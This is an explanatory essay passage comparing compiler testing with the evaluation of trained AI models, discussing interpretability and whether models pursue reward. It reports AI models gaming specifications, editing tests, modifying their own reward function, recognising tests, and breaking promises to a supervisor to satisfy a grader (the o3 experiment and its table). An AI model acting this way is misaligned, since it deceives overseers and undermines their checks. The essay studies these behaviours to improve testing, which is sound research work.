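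A neural network has no such line of code to correct. Olah (2023) explains in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training goes straight from an objective to parameters, without "anything like source code in the middle". Interpretability researchers try to recover something like source code from the network. One obstacle is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. In small test networks, Olah's group saw five features share two dimensions. Five directions spaced evenly in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so increasing one feature by 1 also raises the reading of each neighboring feature by about 0.31. In the same way, an edit meant to change one behavior can also affect others.

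Researchers can sometimes find part of a habit inside the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of the grader, the process that scores the model's answers. Pushing the model's activity away from this representation changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training.

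A habit that is hard to locate is more likely to survive, though no more likely to arise. Developers can train against bad behavior without locating its source, but sometimes training has nothing to penalize. Højmark and colleagues point out that whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a model that follows the grader acts identically to one that does what people intended.

### No source program to compare with

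Compiler testers can compare a program's output at -O3 with its output at -O0 or from another compiler. Model trainers have no reference program that shows the right behavior for a model that gives advice or tidies a shared folder.

Comparing several models is a less reliable way to find faults than comparing several compilers. Correct compilers must agree about a program that has only one meaning, but two good models can give different good answers to the same question. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence that they are right. Yang and colleagues never saw unrelated compilers make the same mistake, but models can pick up faults from each other, as they did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

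A trained model has no source program to compare its behavior against, which makes divergence harder to detect but does not cause it. Yang and colleagues could measure how often LLVM failed on random programs before anyone knew which bugs were responsible. Hacking rates for models mostly include only the hacks that testers planned for or reviewers recognized, so comparing them with compiler failure rates probably makes models look better than they are.

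### Whether a trained model pursues its reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, which need not involve reward. Turner therefore rejects the idea that training copies the reward into the model as its goal, which the comparison with compilation can suggest. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. This reinforces recognizing trash, picking it up and dropping it in. If the robot later learns about the button, its training has given it no particular reason to press the button itself.

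Turner adds that selecting for something does not reliably produce a system that pursues it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies it. If the rewarded object is always the only red one, training equally favors an agent that seeks red things.

Critics of the pressure explanation make a similar argument about GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early language models. OpenAI optimized it heavily to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If GPT-3 wanted a low loss, it would choose to train on the most predictable text available, but it shows no such preference when asked to pick its own training material.

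The GPT-3 example shows that heavy optimization does not necessarily create a desire for a good score. But GPT-3's original training could not have rewarded a preference for easy text, because the developers chose the text and the model's predictions had no effect on what came next. A coding agent's actions, however, affect its score and may include editing the tests, in which case training can directly reinforce the hack.

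A model can also game a specification without pursuing reward. In a later essay, Turner separates specification gaming, such as returning hard-coded answers to pass a test, from reward optimization, in which a system pursues the reward signal for its own sake. People call both reward hacking. Turner accepts that AI models often game specifications and denies only that they optimize reward. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had the chance to modify its own reward function and did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner's objection is therefore compatible with the pressure explanation, which concerns what models do, not why.

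Turner has withdrawn one argument from 2022, that systems would have no information about reward early in training and so could not learn to seek it. Pretraining exposes language models to text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. Others dispute the original claim more broadly. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms, whereas Turner's essay covered one family of them.

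The best evidence against Turner's view comes from Højmark and colleagues, who tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these two goals. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

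| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards completion | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

(The odds are the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it.)

The model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on minor matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, it increasingly sided with the grader against users, leaders or the law. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, so the late version's ability to absorb documents doesn't fully explain its shift toward the grader.

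This is good evidence that training pressure can make a model more responsive to what it predicts the grader will reward. But the trend was weaker and less certain in two of the four main coding tests. The results also do not show that o3 values reward for its own sake, since a model might follow the grader as a means to something else. Disproving Turner's prediction would require o3 to tamper with the reward signal, which it did not do.

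If a model comes to aim at a grader's approval, it becomes less like a compiler. Turner and Garrett Baker compare a child who wants to behave well with one who wants only a mother's good opinion. The two act alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, it finds ways to earn approval without behaving well. GCC applies its faulty rules wherever they happen to match, but an agent like the second child would look for faults in the grader's checks.

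### What carries over from compiler testing

Orion, the tool that deletes unused code, tests compilers by making a change that should not matter, and this idea applies well to AI models. The experiment on o3 also makes such a change, since a model that serves its users should keep doing so when given new information about the grader. Neither test requires knowing the right answer in advance.

Unlike a compiler, a model may recognize a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 noticed that a prompt put the grader's wishes in conflict with the user's, concluded that it was a test and sided with the user. The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training partly to keep the models from recognizing tests.

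Cutting a failure down to a small example is harder with models than with compilers. Most compiler bugs appear every time the tester compiles the same program. If a model cheats in 10% of attempts, it takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of the cheating appearing at least once. A tester who deletes a line from the prompt would need about that many runs to be fairly confident the cheating had stopped.

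Compiler testers also search old versions for the change that introduced a bug. AI developers can similarly test saved versions of a model to narrow down when a behavior developed, but this doesn't identify which training examples caused it.

Test suites remain useful if developers keep some of the tests out of training. A model that trains on a test adapts to it, so its score on that test becomes weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Csmith's method of continually generating new tests works for models on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as arithmetic or making code faster.

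Proofs require an exact specification, but they can be very informative where one exists. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' networks finds the shortest route through a map. They proved that it is exact for distances up to 4,096, and correctly predicted that on a chain of roads each 5 units long, it would first fail at the 820th road, where the distance reaches 4,100. For distances above 4,096, the network outputs 4,096 with no sign of an error, but an ordinary program can detect that value and raise a warning. The proofs also depend on 32-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, a network that measures distances in mazes starts making errors at 684 steps.

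These networks have fewer than 200,000 parameters, and their tasks have exact rules. Nobody has written such rules for giving honest advice or for doing what a colleague would have wanted. Chlipala's menu of safe behaviors would need equally exact rules. But many larger tasks include some requirements that people can specify, such as leaving the test files alone or sending no data outside the company. Developers can enforce those requirements with ordinary code, whatever the model has learned. For the other requirements, they can only sample the model's behavior and judge it case by case.
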